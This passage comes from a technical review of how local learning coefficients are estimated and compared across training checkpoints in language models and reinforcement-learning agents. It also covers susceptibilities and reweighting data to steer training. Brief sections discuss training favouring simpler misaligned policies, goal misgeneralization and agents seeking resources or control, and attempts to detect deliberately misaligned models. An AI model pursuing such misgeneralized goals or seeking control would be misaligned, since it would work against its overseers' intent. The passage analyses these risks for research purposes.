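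| Approximate rank of the Hessian | Inconclusive and very sensitive to the method. |
| Loss increase when a head's output is replaced | Separates several types of head. One version ranks the final heads almost as λ̂ does. |

That last result matters for anyone who only wants to rank the heads of a finished model, because this version of ablation needs no sampler. It replaces a head's output with its output on another input. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the curves over training, and say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from final values. Ablation also identified a first-layer head that behaved unusually for much of training, attending to spaces, but λ̂ showed more clearly that it ended up as an ordinary multigram head.

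The difference between λ̂ and the Hessian trace is expected at these settings. With γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7, as in the study of stages, the soft-rank threshold is a curvature of 4.6. A direction with curvature far above this threshold adds about 1/2 to λ̂, however steep it is, but adds its full curvature to the trace. Wang and colleagues found curvatures of up to about 5,000 during training, so a few steep directions can dominate the trace.

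Such steep directions also cause problems for the sampler. With a step size of 0.001 and nβ = 21.7, an SGLD chain overshoots further at each step in directions where the curvature exceeds about 180. The chains still gave stable estimates, presumably because the loss stops being quadratic further from the checkpoint. The figure of 5,000 may also be too high for the full data, since the rank calculation used only three samples of text. But if the curvatures are anywhere near that size, the chains were not sampling the intended distribution around the checkpoint.

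The temperature also affected the shape of the curves. When Wang and colleagues measured the whole model on other datasets, the dip in LM3 flattened for many of them and moved about 500 to 1,000 steps earlier for the rest. They attribute this mainly to a change in nβ from 23 to 30 rather than to the data. If they are right, the dip, which is the only feature of the language model's curve that runs against the loss, is sensitive to a small change in a setting that experimenters choose largely for convenience.

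### Compressibility in Pythia

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from larger models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They reason that a network whose loss is insensitive to its exact weights should still work when those weights are stored less precisely, so λ̂ and resistance to compression should rise together. They support this with a theorem and an informal argument, which both rely on the asymptotic volume law, and with an experiment that does not.

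The theorem is about sending data in a two-part code. The sender first names a probability distribution from the model and then sends the data encoded with it. The redundancy is the extra length compared with a sender who knows the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues build a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution in the model is within a divergence of about 1/n of one on the list. Each gets a name whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that lies within that distance of it, so distributions that occupy more volume have shorter names. By the volume law, naming one close to the truth costs about λ log n, and the redundancy is

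R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1).

This has the same form as the penalty in the free energy. Here λ is the coefficient for the whole parameter space rather than for one checkpoint. The proof needs much the same conditions and also assumes that no outcome has a probability below some fixed minimum. Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption of independent samples a "severe theoretical weakness" for language.

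Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument for the separate problem of storing a trained network's weights. Rounding every weight to a grid with spacing h places the network in a cell of volume h^d. If that volume is no larger than the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε, the excess loss should stay below ε. By this argument, storage takes about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

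However, a cell whose volume is no larger than the region's may still not fit inside it. Take the loss u² with a second parameter v that has no effect, so that λ = 1/2 and d = 2. For ε = 0.0001, the rule allows a spacing of 0.1. Rounding can then move u by 0.05 and raise the loss to 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. Because the grid has the same spacing in every direction, it has to be fine enough for the steepest one, so the flat direction does not reduce the number of bits needed. The formula would suit a code that uses fewer bits for flat directions, which simple rounding does not.

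Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They left out later checkpoints because training appeared to become unstable. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats. They estimated λ̂ with γ = 300 and nβ = 30, using a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter.

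Within each model, checkpoints with a higher λ̂ needed more levels. Straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98, meaning that λ̂ accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the number of levels. The fits leave out some checkpoints, because the relationship is linear over only part of training. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

- When the range of the grid was set by the largest weight instead of being chosen to minimize the loss, the straight-line fits were worse.
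- Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank approximations mostly showed the expected trend, but in the 6.9B model the compressibility stopped changing late in training while λ̂ kept rising.
- Adding random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend. Noise of the same absolute size for every weight gave a more complicated pattern, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
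- Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with λ̂.

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise steadily during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the number of levels against the training step and got similar curves, which they say is expected because λ̂ increases with the step. The step is known without any measurement, whereas one estimate of λ̂ for the 6.9B model took about three and a half hours on an H200 GPU. Finding the number of levels is also simpler than computing λ̂, since it only requires rounding the weights and measuring the loss. The study doesn't compare networks at the same step or statistically remove the effect of the step and the loss, so it doesn't show that λ̂ adds information.

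The numbers do not fit the informal theory either. The estimates are in the hundreds, and with ε = 0.5 the formula converts an estimate of 300 for the 6.9B model to less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, far too little to affect the number of levels. An excess loss of 0.5 nats is also not close to the limit in which the volume law holds, and the sampled networks are even further from it. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 300 means that their loss is on average 10 nats higher than the checkpoint's.

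Urdshals and colleagues present compressibility as an independent check on LLC estimates. It doesn't depend on the sampler, and the check would have failed if, for example, λ̂ had fallen while the models became harder to compress. The result therefore supports the claim that λ̂ tracks a real increase in sensitivity to the weights, but it doesn't show that λ̂ is close to λ. Urdshals and colleagues give the same caveat about the absolute values, and say that comparing checkpoints relies on the hypothesis that the effect of temperature "does not confound comparisons" across training.

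### Is the signal specific to circuits?

Changes that occur at about the same time are not enough to link λ̂ to circuit formation. A network is always learning something, and a search through many measurements will often find a change near any given boundary. The induction circuit, for example, developed over three of the five stages, so most boundaries would have fallen within that period. Its heads began to read one another's outputs in LM2, attention to the previous token strengthened over LM3 and LM4, and the induction heads appeared in LM4.

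A more demanding test needs control cases in which no circuit forms, where λ̂ should change comparatively little. It also needs several training runs in which the circuit forms at different times, to see whether the timing of changes in λ̂ shifts with it. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the stage division across seeds, but they limit their interpretation of each stage to the run they examined. In Pythia-1B, changes in the soft rank hardly followed the components of the bracket circuit.

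Changes in λ̂ are easier to interpret in grokking. The training loss is already near zero during the long delay before the network generalizes, so a falling loss cannot change λ̂ much. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. They estimated λ̂ on the training data of small modular-addition networks and report that it tracks the onset of generalization and varies with the severity of the delay across training settings. The estimate is useful here because the training loss gives little warning of generalization.

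Besides the loss, another possible explanation is a change in the size of the weights. Earlier work that Cullen and colleagues cite relates grokking to such changes, which can also alter how much a random perturbation of fixed size raises the loss. The result also concerns the loss on a fixed training set rather than the population loss, so it is evidence about how well the network tolerates perturbations on the examples it has seen. Language models provide no equally clean case because their loss keeps falling for most of training.

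## When can two checkpoints be compared?

The argument for trusting changes in λ̂ but not its absolute value rests on writing λ̂ = λ + b, where b is the total error from finite temperature, localization and sampling. For checkpoints A and B,

λ̂_B − λ̂_A = (λ_B − λ_A) + (b_B − b_A).

If the error b is the same at both checkpoints, it cancels and the estimated difference is exact. The estimated order is still correct as long as b_B − b_A has the same sign as the true difference or is smaller in magnitude. The errors can therefore be large without changing the order. For example, an estimator that returned a fifth of λ at every checkpoint would rank them all correctly.

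Some errors are shared in this way. In their SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues averaged the loss over every step of each chain, including early steps when the weights had barely moved. Averaging only the last 60 steps raised the estimates by a median factor of 1.9 (excluding those near zero) but hardly changed the ranking of components within a checkpoint (median correlation 0.994). Comparing components at one checkpoint is easier than comparing checkpoints thousands of steps apart, because the rest of the network is the same.

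### An order that depends on temperature

For a quadratic loss, the soft-rank formula gives the exact error from finite temperature. Each direction with positive curvature μ adds 1/2 to λ, but its contribution to λ̂ is smaller by (1/2)/(1 + nβμ/γ). The total error therefore depends on how many directions have positive curvature near or below γ/(nβ), and this number can differ greatly between two checkpoints.

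Suppose checkpoint A has 10 directions of curvature 1. Checkpoint B has 4 directions of curvature 1 and 40 of curvature 0.01. All other directions are flat, and γ = 1 (a localization radius of r = 1). Perfect sampling gives these estimates:

| nβ | λ̂ at A | λ̂ at B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 16.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Limit (λ) | 5 | 22 |

At nβ = 10, the error is −0.5 at A and −18.4 at B. These errors differ by 17.9, which is more than the true difference of 17, so the estimates put A and B in the wrong order. Researchers have used both nβ = 10 and nβ = 30 for Pythia models, and in this example the two values give opposite orders.

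A ranks higher at low nβ, where the order follows total curvature (10 at A, 4.4 at B), and B ranks higher at high nβ, where it follows the number of curved directions (10 at A, 44 at B). Whenever these two comparisons disagree, the order must reverse at some temperature. If we list each checkpoint's curvatures from largest to smallest and one checkpoint has the larger curvature at every position, the order cannot reverse.

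One checkpoint can have a higher λ̂ than another at every temperature even when both have the same λ. This happens, for example, if every curvature doubles between the two. In the range where Pythia-1B's estimates grow as the 0.6 power of nβ, this doubling would raise λ̂ by about half.

### Does this happen in training?

A reversal requires training to add shallow directions while the total curvature falls, or the opposite. Learning rare patterns could add shallow directions.

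In the regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied, λ̂ and the Hessian's curvature sometimes moved in opposite directions between checkpoints, which is the disagreement needed for their order to reverse. From about step 20,000, λ̂ kept rising for a while as the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues began to fall. From about step 120,000, those curvature measures rose while λ̂ was falling. If the loss around each checkpoint were quadratic, with no negative curvatures, λ̂ at a low enough nβ would be proportional to the trace, so it would order many of these checkpoints the other way. The real loss is not exactly quadratic, so these results are a reason to run the test but don't prove that the order reverses.

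The curvature spectra of Pythia-1B also changed shape. Ji and colleagues report that at nβ/γ = 10⁶, the median component's estimate at step 8,000 is 8.2% of the value it would have if it stayed proportional to nβ, compared with 4.3% at the final step. A component with typical spectra at both steps would therefore have a lower estimate at the final step at that nβ/γ, unless its Fisher trace had risen at least 1.9-fold. The Fisher trace of one head in the eighth layer, which belongs to the bracket circuit, rises from 0.064 to 0.081 between the two steps. If its spectra are typical, its estimate rises from 6.0 to 7.0 at nβ/γ = 100 but falls from about 5,200 to 3,500 at nβ/γ = 10⁶.

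The obvious check is to sweep the temperature at every checkpoint being compared, because a sweep at one doesn't show how the estimate at another will change. In the toy example, checkpoint A's estimate is already close to a plateau at nβ = 10, which gives no sign that B's will grow sixfold.

### Growing weights

With γ fixed, the sampler can move each weight the same absolute distance at every checkpoint. Weights usually grow during training, so that distance becomes a smaller fraction of a typical weight. If the network normalizes a layer's output, doubling that layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the curvatures by four. λ stays the same, as Lau and colleagues proved, but λ̂ can fall to as little as a quarter of its previous value.

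In Pythia-1B, the choice of weight units could reverse the trend of a component's Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues measured the trace for seven components, both in units of the final weights and in units of each checkpoint's own weights. The median rank correlation between the two versions of the trajectory was 0.60. An ordering of checkpoints is more credible if it holds in both units than if it holds in only one.

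Weight size can also be a rival explanation for a result, as with the link between the SGLD estimates in Pythia-1B and the probe for bracket distance. The median correlation was about 0.60 after controlling for training step and loss. Controlling for weight size as well lowered it to 0.46, or to 0.24 on strings with two types of bracket. The inverse of the weight size, which takes almost no compute, had a correlation of 0.51 after removing the trend over training.

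### Checkpoints that are not minima

Early checkpoints are usually further from a minimum than late ones, so the sampler's drift downhill can lower λ̂ by more, up to nβ times the possible fall in loss. In a formula from Ji and colleagues for a one-parameter quadratic loss, a direction whose curvature is exactly at the soft-rank threshold already produces three-quarters of this maximum reduction.

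This error shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so it differs between checkpoints. It can be as large as the changes that researchers interpret. In the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, λ̂ dipped by 1.57 during the third stage. At their nβ of 21.7, a change of 0.07 nats in how far the chains could lower the loss would produce that dip.

λ̂ also tends to rise over training because the checkpoint's own loss falls. Both effects lower early estimates relative to late ones, so a rise in λ̂ is weaker evidence of a structural change than a fall is.

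Two checks can separate these effects from changes in geometry. The first plots the mean loss of the sampled networks, L(w*) + λ̂/(nβ), beside the checkpoint's own loss. If the checkpoint's loss changes but the mean sampled loss does not, the λ̂ curve contains no information beyond the loss curve. The second repeats the measurement using divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. A change that appears with both losses cannot come from the sampler moving to lower loss than the checkpoint's.

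### Errors from the sampler

Sampling errors can differ between points in the same model. In the linear networks studied in *From Global to Local*, SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate points but not at typical ones. If training moved a network towards a more degenerate point, SGLD would therefore exaggerate the fall in λ.

The error also depends on how far the samples are from the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues compared sampled estimates with the soft-rank formula at six checkpoints. For the MLP in the third layer, with displacements of about 0.4 of a typical weight and nβ = 1,000, the sampled estimate was 2% above the formula at step 0, 44% above it at step 2,000 and 27% above it at step 32,000. With displacements of 0.05, the two agreed to within 1.2% for every component and checkpoint tested, but the sampled estimate then reflected little more than total curvature.

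Researchers normally tune the sampler on one checkpoint and use the same settings for the whole training run. Hoogland and colleagues did this for the regression model, then checked the settings on several earlier checkpoints. They warn that settings that work well at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints. Their main diagnostic is a plot of the running estimate against the number of steps, which can show whether chains have diverged, have not settled or have moved to a region of lower loss.

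Tuning nβ and γ separately for each checkpoint would make the estimates incomparable, because those settings define the distribution being sampled. The step size and chain length only affect how well the sampler approximates that distribution, so they can differ between checkpoints, provided that the chains converge and adjusting either setting further doesn't change the estimate.

A bad step size is easy to miss. *From Global to Local* also reports tests on attention heads in a four-layer language model, where the true coefficients are unknown. The adaptive sampler RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed outright, but SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

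Running several chains with different random seeds helps detect such errors. In their temperature sweep, Ji and colleagues ran four chains for each setting and required the variation between chains to be close to the variation within them. They sampled both the true loss and its quadratic approximation, and 405 of the 630 pairs passed this test. Failures were most common at nβ of 100,000 or more, where a plateau would be easiest to find.

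Using the same seeds at every checkpoint can cancel some of the sampling noise in the difference between two checkpoints' estimates, because both are computed with the same random draws. But measuring how precise that difference is requires repeating the whole comparison with new seeds.

### Measuring volume at a fixed tolerance

Another approach is to measure a volume at a stated tolerance instead of taking the limit. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and choose a tolerance, usually a divergence of 0.01 nats from its predictions. The neighbourhood consists of all parameters that a straight line from the trained network can reach without exceeding the tolerance. Its local volume is the probability that a random draw from the network's initialization distribution lands inside it.

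The volume can be estimated by picking random directions and searching along each one for the distance R at which the divergence reaches the tolerance. If we ignore the weighting by the initialization distribution, the volume is proportional to the average of R^d over all directions. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of this, but a few directions with very large R dominate the true average, and a practical sample almost never includes them.

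For example, suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, but nearly every random direction gives an R of about 1.4. For a model with 31 million parameters, the estimate would be too small by about 26 million orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for the choice. They find those directions from running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common optimizer, already stores. An unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is very unlikely to be far too high, so they treat a larger estimate as more accurate.

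The estimated probability for Pythia 31M is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is nearly 40 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a standard single-precision number. Weights far from their initial distribution can explain some of this, but the true volume may also be much larger than estimated.

The measurement takes little compute. It typically uses 100 random directions, with a short search for each that needs only forward passes through the network. By comparison, Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 gradient steps per checkpoint for their language model.

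During the training of Pythia 31M, the local volume dropped rapidly at first and then fell smoothly. The estimates with and without the Adam correction moved in parallel, which is some evidence that their errors were similar across checkpoints. Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had trained to do badly on a set of held-out images. This "poisoned" network had the larger volume for much of training but the smaller one after about step 30,000, when the two networks' losses on new images also separated. They had predicted that the poisoned network would end with the smaller volume, and they suggest that its volume was larger earlier because poisoning initially slowed learning.

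Local volume includes information that λ leaves out. For a quadratic loss, it depends on the product of all the curvatures, which appears in the constant term of the free energy. But which checkpoint has the larger volume can still depend on the tolerance. In the toy example, the corresponding free energy is higher at A when nβ is below about 100 and higher at B when it is above. Between 16.5 and 100, λ̂ is higher at B even though the free energy is higher at A, because λ̂ is the rate at which the free energy grows rather than its total.

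The low-compute estimator also has an error that can differ between checkpoints. Without the Adam correction, a typical R depends on the average curvature, so the estimate mostly reflects the same total curvature as λ̂ at low nβ. It understates the volume by an amount that depends on how widely the curvatures are spread, and that spread changes during training.

The method also can't easily recover λ. Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume of Pythia 31M grew roughly as the tolerance to the power d/2, which would suggest a regular model. They attribute this to their choice of loss or to the Gaussian weighting, but the sampling could also produce this exponent. Almost every random direction has some component along a curved one. For small tolerances, R is therefore proportional to the square root of the tolerance, and R^d to the tolerance to the power d/2, even if most directions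 are exactly flat.

Later tests of practical uses were discouraging. EleutherAI tried to tell deliberately misaligned models from aligned ones by their local volume, and the misaligned models were slightly less sensitive to weight changes on average. In a separate test of spotting anomalous inputs, the two methods based on local volume scored 0.38 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the network's activations scored up to 0.76. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this research.

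### What a paper has to report

For readers to believe that one checkpoint has a higher coefficient than another, a paper should report:

- **The sampled distribution.** This means nβ, γ, the units of the weights, and whether the loss is a sum or an average over tokens. All but the units' scale at each checkpoint must be the same throughout the comparison.
- **The order at several temperatures.** A range of at least a hundredfold in nβ would have exposed the reversal in the toy example. The paper should also say whether the order survives a change of weight units.
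- **Both losses.** Readers need the checkpoint's loss and the mean loss of the sampled networks, along with how far the samples moved relative to a typical weight.
- **The spread over independent seeds.** The difference between checkpoints should be clearly larger than this spread, and the chains should pass a convergence test at both.
- **Simpler predictors.** The paper should show what λ̂ adds to the training step, the loss, the weight size and the Fisher trace.

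If the order of two checkpoints passes these tests without a plateau, it is established only for the range of temperatures tested. Extending it to λ requires a plateau at both checkpoints, or other evidence that shallower directions would not change the order. Ji and colleagues come closest to this standard in a language model. Their spectra give the quadratic part of λ̂ at any temperature for all 154 checkpoints, but they cover a single bracket-matching task and show no plateau.

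## What does alignment work need from the measurement?

Two networks can pass the same tests and still behave differently in new situations, because they reach their answers in different ways. Many algorithms fit the data, and Levine treats which one training selects as a problem for AI safety. Alignment researchers hope measurements of the loss landscape will help them detect when a structure forms inside a network, tell apart solutions that behave alike, and steer training by changing the data.

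Their claims depend on the fixed-dimension theorems to very different degrees:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Learning favours a simple, misaligned solution over a complex, aligned one | A free energy formula that is accurate at the actual amount of data, and training that behaves like Bayesian sampling |
| Part of a network responds to a particular pattern in the data | A covariance at one finite temperature, and a sampler that estimates it well |
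| A particular change to the training data will change what the network learns | A measured response that predicts the result of retraining |

Detecting when a structure forms also needs only finite-temperature estimates, provided that they are comparable between checkpoints.

### Why a simpler policy might win

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The regret G(w) is the amount by which the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues, first released in January 2026) extends Watanabe's expansion to this setting by replacing the loss with regret.

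Their generalized posterior weights each policy by exp(−nG_n(w)) times its prior probability, where G_n estimates the regret from n recorded episodes. The episodes can come from other policies, such as earlier checkpoints of the same agent. The estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to episodes that the policy in question would produce more often. For a small region U around a local minimum w₀ of the regret, the theorem gives

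F_n(U) = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n + o_P(log n),

where the last term grows more slowly than log n.

Now compare an optimal policy with a simpler one whose regret is higher by δG and whose λ is lower by δλ. Ignoring the last term, the posterior favours the simpler policy as long as

δλ > (n/log n) · δG.

The alignment argument depends on this inequality. Guarantees that an agent is safe usually assume that training gets close to an optimal policy. If a simpler policy with higher regret is also misaligned, the posterior can give it more weight until n passes a critical value. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during most of training but differs elsewhere. They suggest the same logic could explain why some agents would seek resources or control, because one general habit may be simpler than many behaviours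 tailored to separate environments. Their experiments do not test that suggestion, and a habit that is simple to describe need not have a low λ.

### The gridworld experiment

The test of the theory used a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The mouse gets a larger reward the sooner it reaches the cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was fixed in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and equally likely to be in any cell in the rest. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by a basic policy-gradient method.

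Training went through three phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the second, it headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average λ̂ was 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ̂ rose, as the theory predicts. Stopping the run shown in the paper after 2,000 checkpoints would have produced a mouse that sought the corner instead of the cheese.

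Not every run followed this sequence. The researchers chose the main setting because it produced both transitions most often. With a weaker penalty for delay (a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98), some settings never produced the corner-seeking phase.

As in language models, λ̂ can rise simply because the checkpoint improves while the sampled policies stay as bad as before. This can't explain why λ̂ gradually fell during the final phase, when the policy and its regret hardly changed.

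### Does the argument survive outside the theorem?

The theorem requires that no possible episode has a higher reward than the best expected reward from its starting point. Deterministic environments satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy, but games of chance often don't. If the best option is a bet that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, a win exceeds the expected reward of 0.5.

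The alignment argument is about suboptimal policies, which must also satisfy a version of the relatively finite variance condition. The condition fails if nearby policies have the same average regret but produce different mixtures of imperfect episodes. The policy must also be a local minimum of the regret, which is doubtful for the first phase of the gridworld. On the top row, the mouse wastes half its moves by running into the wall. Shifting a little probability from "up" to "left" there would lower the regret, so the policy is a local minimum only if no small change in the weights can make that shift. It may instead be close to a saddle point, where the volume law gives no exponent.

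The critical amount of data also depends on the units of reward. From the estimates above, δλ between the last two phases is about 203. If δG were 0.1, the critical n would be about 20,000 episodes. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the optimal policy and λ unchanged but reduce the critical n to about 1,500. In supervised learning, the loss is a log probability, which fixes the scale. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the scale, so we can't use the formula to predict how many episodes a real agent needs without separately justifying that choice.

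A weaker version of the argument holds at any n, because a large region of parameters with slightly higher regret can have more posterior probability than a small region with lower regret. By the theorem, λ alone describes the relevant size once n is large enough. At realistic n, a researcher would have to compare the free energies themselves, for example by integrating λ̂ over a range of temperatures for each policy.

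This matters even when two policies have equal regret. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, seeking cheese and seeking the corner earn the same reward, and agents trained this way learn to seek the corner. The regret terms cancel, so the policy with the lower λ is favoured in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, the constant terms can still favour the policy with the higher λ.

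Applying results about Bayesian sampling to gradient training requires the further assumption that stochastic gradient descent finds the solutions a posterior favours. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe this as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues also leave open how gradient training relates to the posterior, and treat the theory as a source of predictions to test.

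The gridworld results do not distinguish the Bayesian explanation from a simpler one, in which training stalls wherever the gradient is small. For example, a higher discount factor delayed the move to corner-seeking. A higher discount factor penalizes slow routes less, which reduces the difference in regret and so raises the critical n, but it also weakens the gradient. A better test would compare policies with similar gradients but different free energies.

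### Susceptibilities

Other measurements avoid claims about which solution learning prefers. A susceptibility describes how some property of the sampled networks would change if the data changed slightly. Let φ(w) be the property, called an observable, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the sampled distribution. Now move a small fraction h of the data's weight from the original distribution to another one. Write ΔL(w) for the loss on the new distribution minus the loss on the original. The susceptibility is

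χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov[φ, ΔL].

The covariance appears because the change in data multiplies the weight of each sampled network by exp(−nβhΔL). Networks that do badly on the new data lose weight. If those networks tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Researchers can therefore predict the response from samples they already have, without retraining.

A one-parameter example shows how the covariance formula works and where it fails. Let the loss be w²/2, take nβ = 100, and let φ be the loss itself, so that its average is 0.005. Suppose one text has a loss of 2w². Moving 1% of the weight to that text lowers the average to 0.00485, and the formula gives the same value to three digits. If we moved all the weight, the formula would give an average of −0.01, which is impossible because the loss is never negative. The true average would be 0.00125.

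In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied susceptibilities to the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer from the studies of LLC curves. For each attention head, the observable was the rise in loss when only that head's weights moved. Its average is the refined LLC estimate divided by nβ, so the susceptibility describes how that estimate would respond to a change in the data. They shifted the training text towards sources such as code or legal documents and collected the responses in a matrix, with heads on one axis and data sources on the other. The main patterns in this matrix separated induction heads from multigram heads.

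### Clusters in Pythia

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same method on Pythia-14M. They took 780,000 examples of a token in its context from 13 parts of the Pile. For each example, they computed one susceptibility per attention head, which predicts how that head would respond if the example had more weight in training.

They then linked examples with similar lists and searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out. This produced 510 clusters. Asterisks that meant multiplication and asterisks that marked italics fell into different clusters. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their examples.

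Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters, or 50.8%. The features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the smaller model. To match, a feature had to respond strongly to a cluster's tokens and weakly to those of randomly chosen other clusters. The matches are evidence that the clusters are not just noise from the sampler, but they can be inexact. For example, a general feature for opening brackets could match a cluster that contains only the brackets of function calls.

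The clusters also held together when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In every larger model, the share of links leading outside the original clusters was well below the share for random groups of examples, where nearly all links lead outside. Random groups are an easy comparison, however, because many clusters consist of examples of a single token. A harder comparison would use groups that share a token but mix its uses. New searches in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, which could reflect noisier sampling or more complex responses.

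### Where a limit still enters

The covariance formula holds at any inverse temperature and for any number of parameters, and it does not require a volume law or a plateau. The formula uses the population loss, but an experiment has only a finite sample of text. Assuming relatively finite variance, Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear response estimators for singular statistical models* that the covariance computed from a sample approaches the population covariance as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero.

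Experimenters normally hold nβ fixed, which is an easier case. If the parameters stay within a bounded region, the empirical loss approaches the population loss as the sample grows, and the two covariances converge by the ordinary law of large numbers. Singular learning theory matters for the harder case where nβ also grows.

The sampler is a more serious concern. SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that longer chains don't remove, and at standard settings SGLD moved Pythia-1B's weights by several times their typical size. A covariance over such samples would describe damaged networks. Recognizable clusters are evidence that the samples retain useful information, but they don't prove that the estimates equal the covariances in the formula.

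### Steering training through data

If susceptibilities predict how observables respond to changes in the data, one can also use them to find a change in the data that would produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let dh be a list of changes to the data weights, dμ the resulting changes in the observables, and χ the matrix of susceptibilities. Apart from factors of nβ, dμ = χ dh. The solution dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, is the smallest change in the data that produces the desired dμ to first order.

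In their first experiment, they gave the tokens most strongly associated with the 3-million-parameter transformer's induction circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost never formed with a weight of 0, and they formed earlier with weights of 2 and 4. Normal training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a weight of 4 often produced three.

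This experiment also provides controls that studies of LLC curves have mostly lacked. The heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about ten times smaller when the circuit failed to form, and they rose earlier when it formed earlier. Responses to word parts, numbers and opening brackets also changed, so the effect was not perfectly specific. The tokens could also easily have been chosen without susceptibilities, because a model that never learns from repeated sequences is unlikely to develop a circuit that predicts them.

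The second experiment tested whether patterning can control which of two algorithms a model learns. Transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were incorrectly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted strings reveal which rule it learned, because only a model that checks nesting rejects them.

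Wang and Murfet planned to raise the λ̂ of the unwanted solution, since a posterior puts more weight on the solution with the lower λ when losses are equal. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and identified two types of string that affected the solutions differently. For each type, they made a training set with more strings of that type and trained 100 models on it. Both rules classify the added strings correctly.

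| Training data | Predicted effect | Observed effect on λ̂ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher λ̂ for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Higher λ̂ for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when the data contained more "almost nested" strings. With more "almost equal" strings, more models learned nesting, but λ̂ did not change as intended, although the difference in λ̂ between the two solutions still changed in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a first-order prediction.

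The retraining results are strong evidence that the added strings affect which rule a model learns, but weaker evidence that λ is the reason. An "almost nested" string ends with two extra closing brackets, so rejecting it requires an accurate count. Many "almost equal" strings have closing brackets with nothing to match, so a model that checks nesting can reject them easily. Gradient descent could favour whichever rule the new examples make easier to learn, regardless of its λ.

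### Debiasing a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method at a much larger scale to a practical problem with reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model is itself trained on pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked one as better. Reward models often learn to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses, regardless of their content.

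The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs. They measured bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The better response is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal comparisons, and the worse response has the more elaborate style in Hard comparisons. The observables were the losses on these three splits, and the target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. The researchers used patterning to turn this target into a weight for every training pair, then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

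They also tried a finer target with 15 losses, which separated the benchmark's subjects. These are the average accuracies over five training runs, in percent:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
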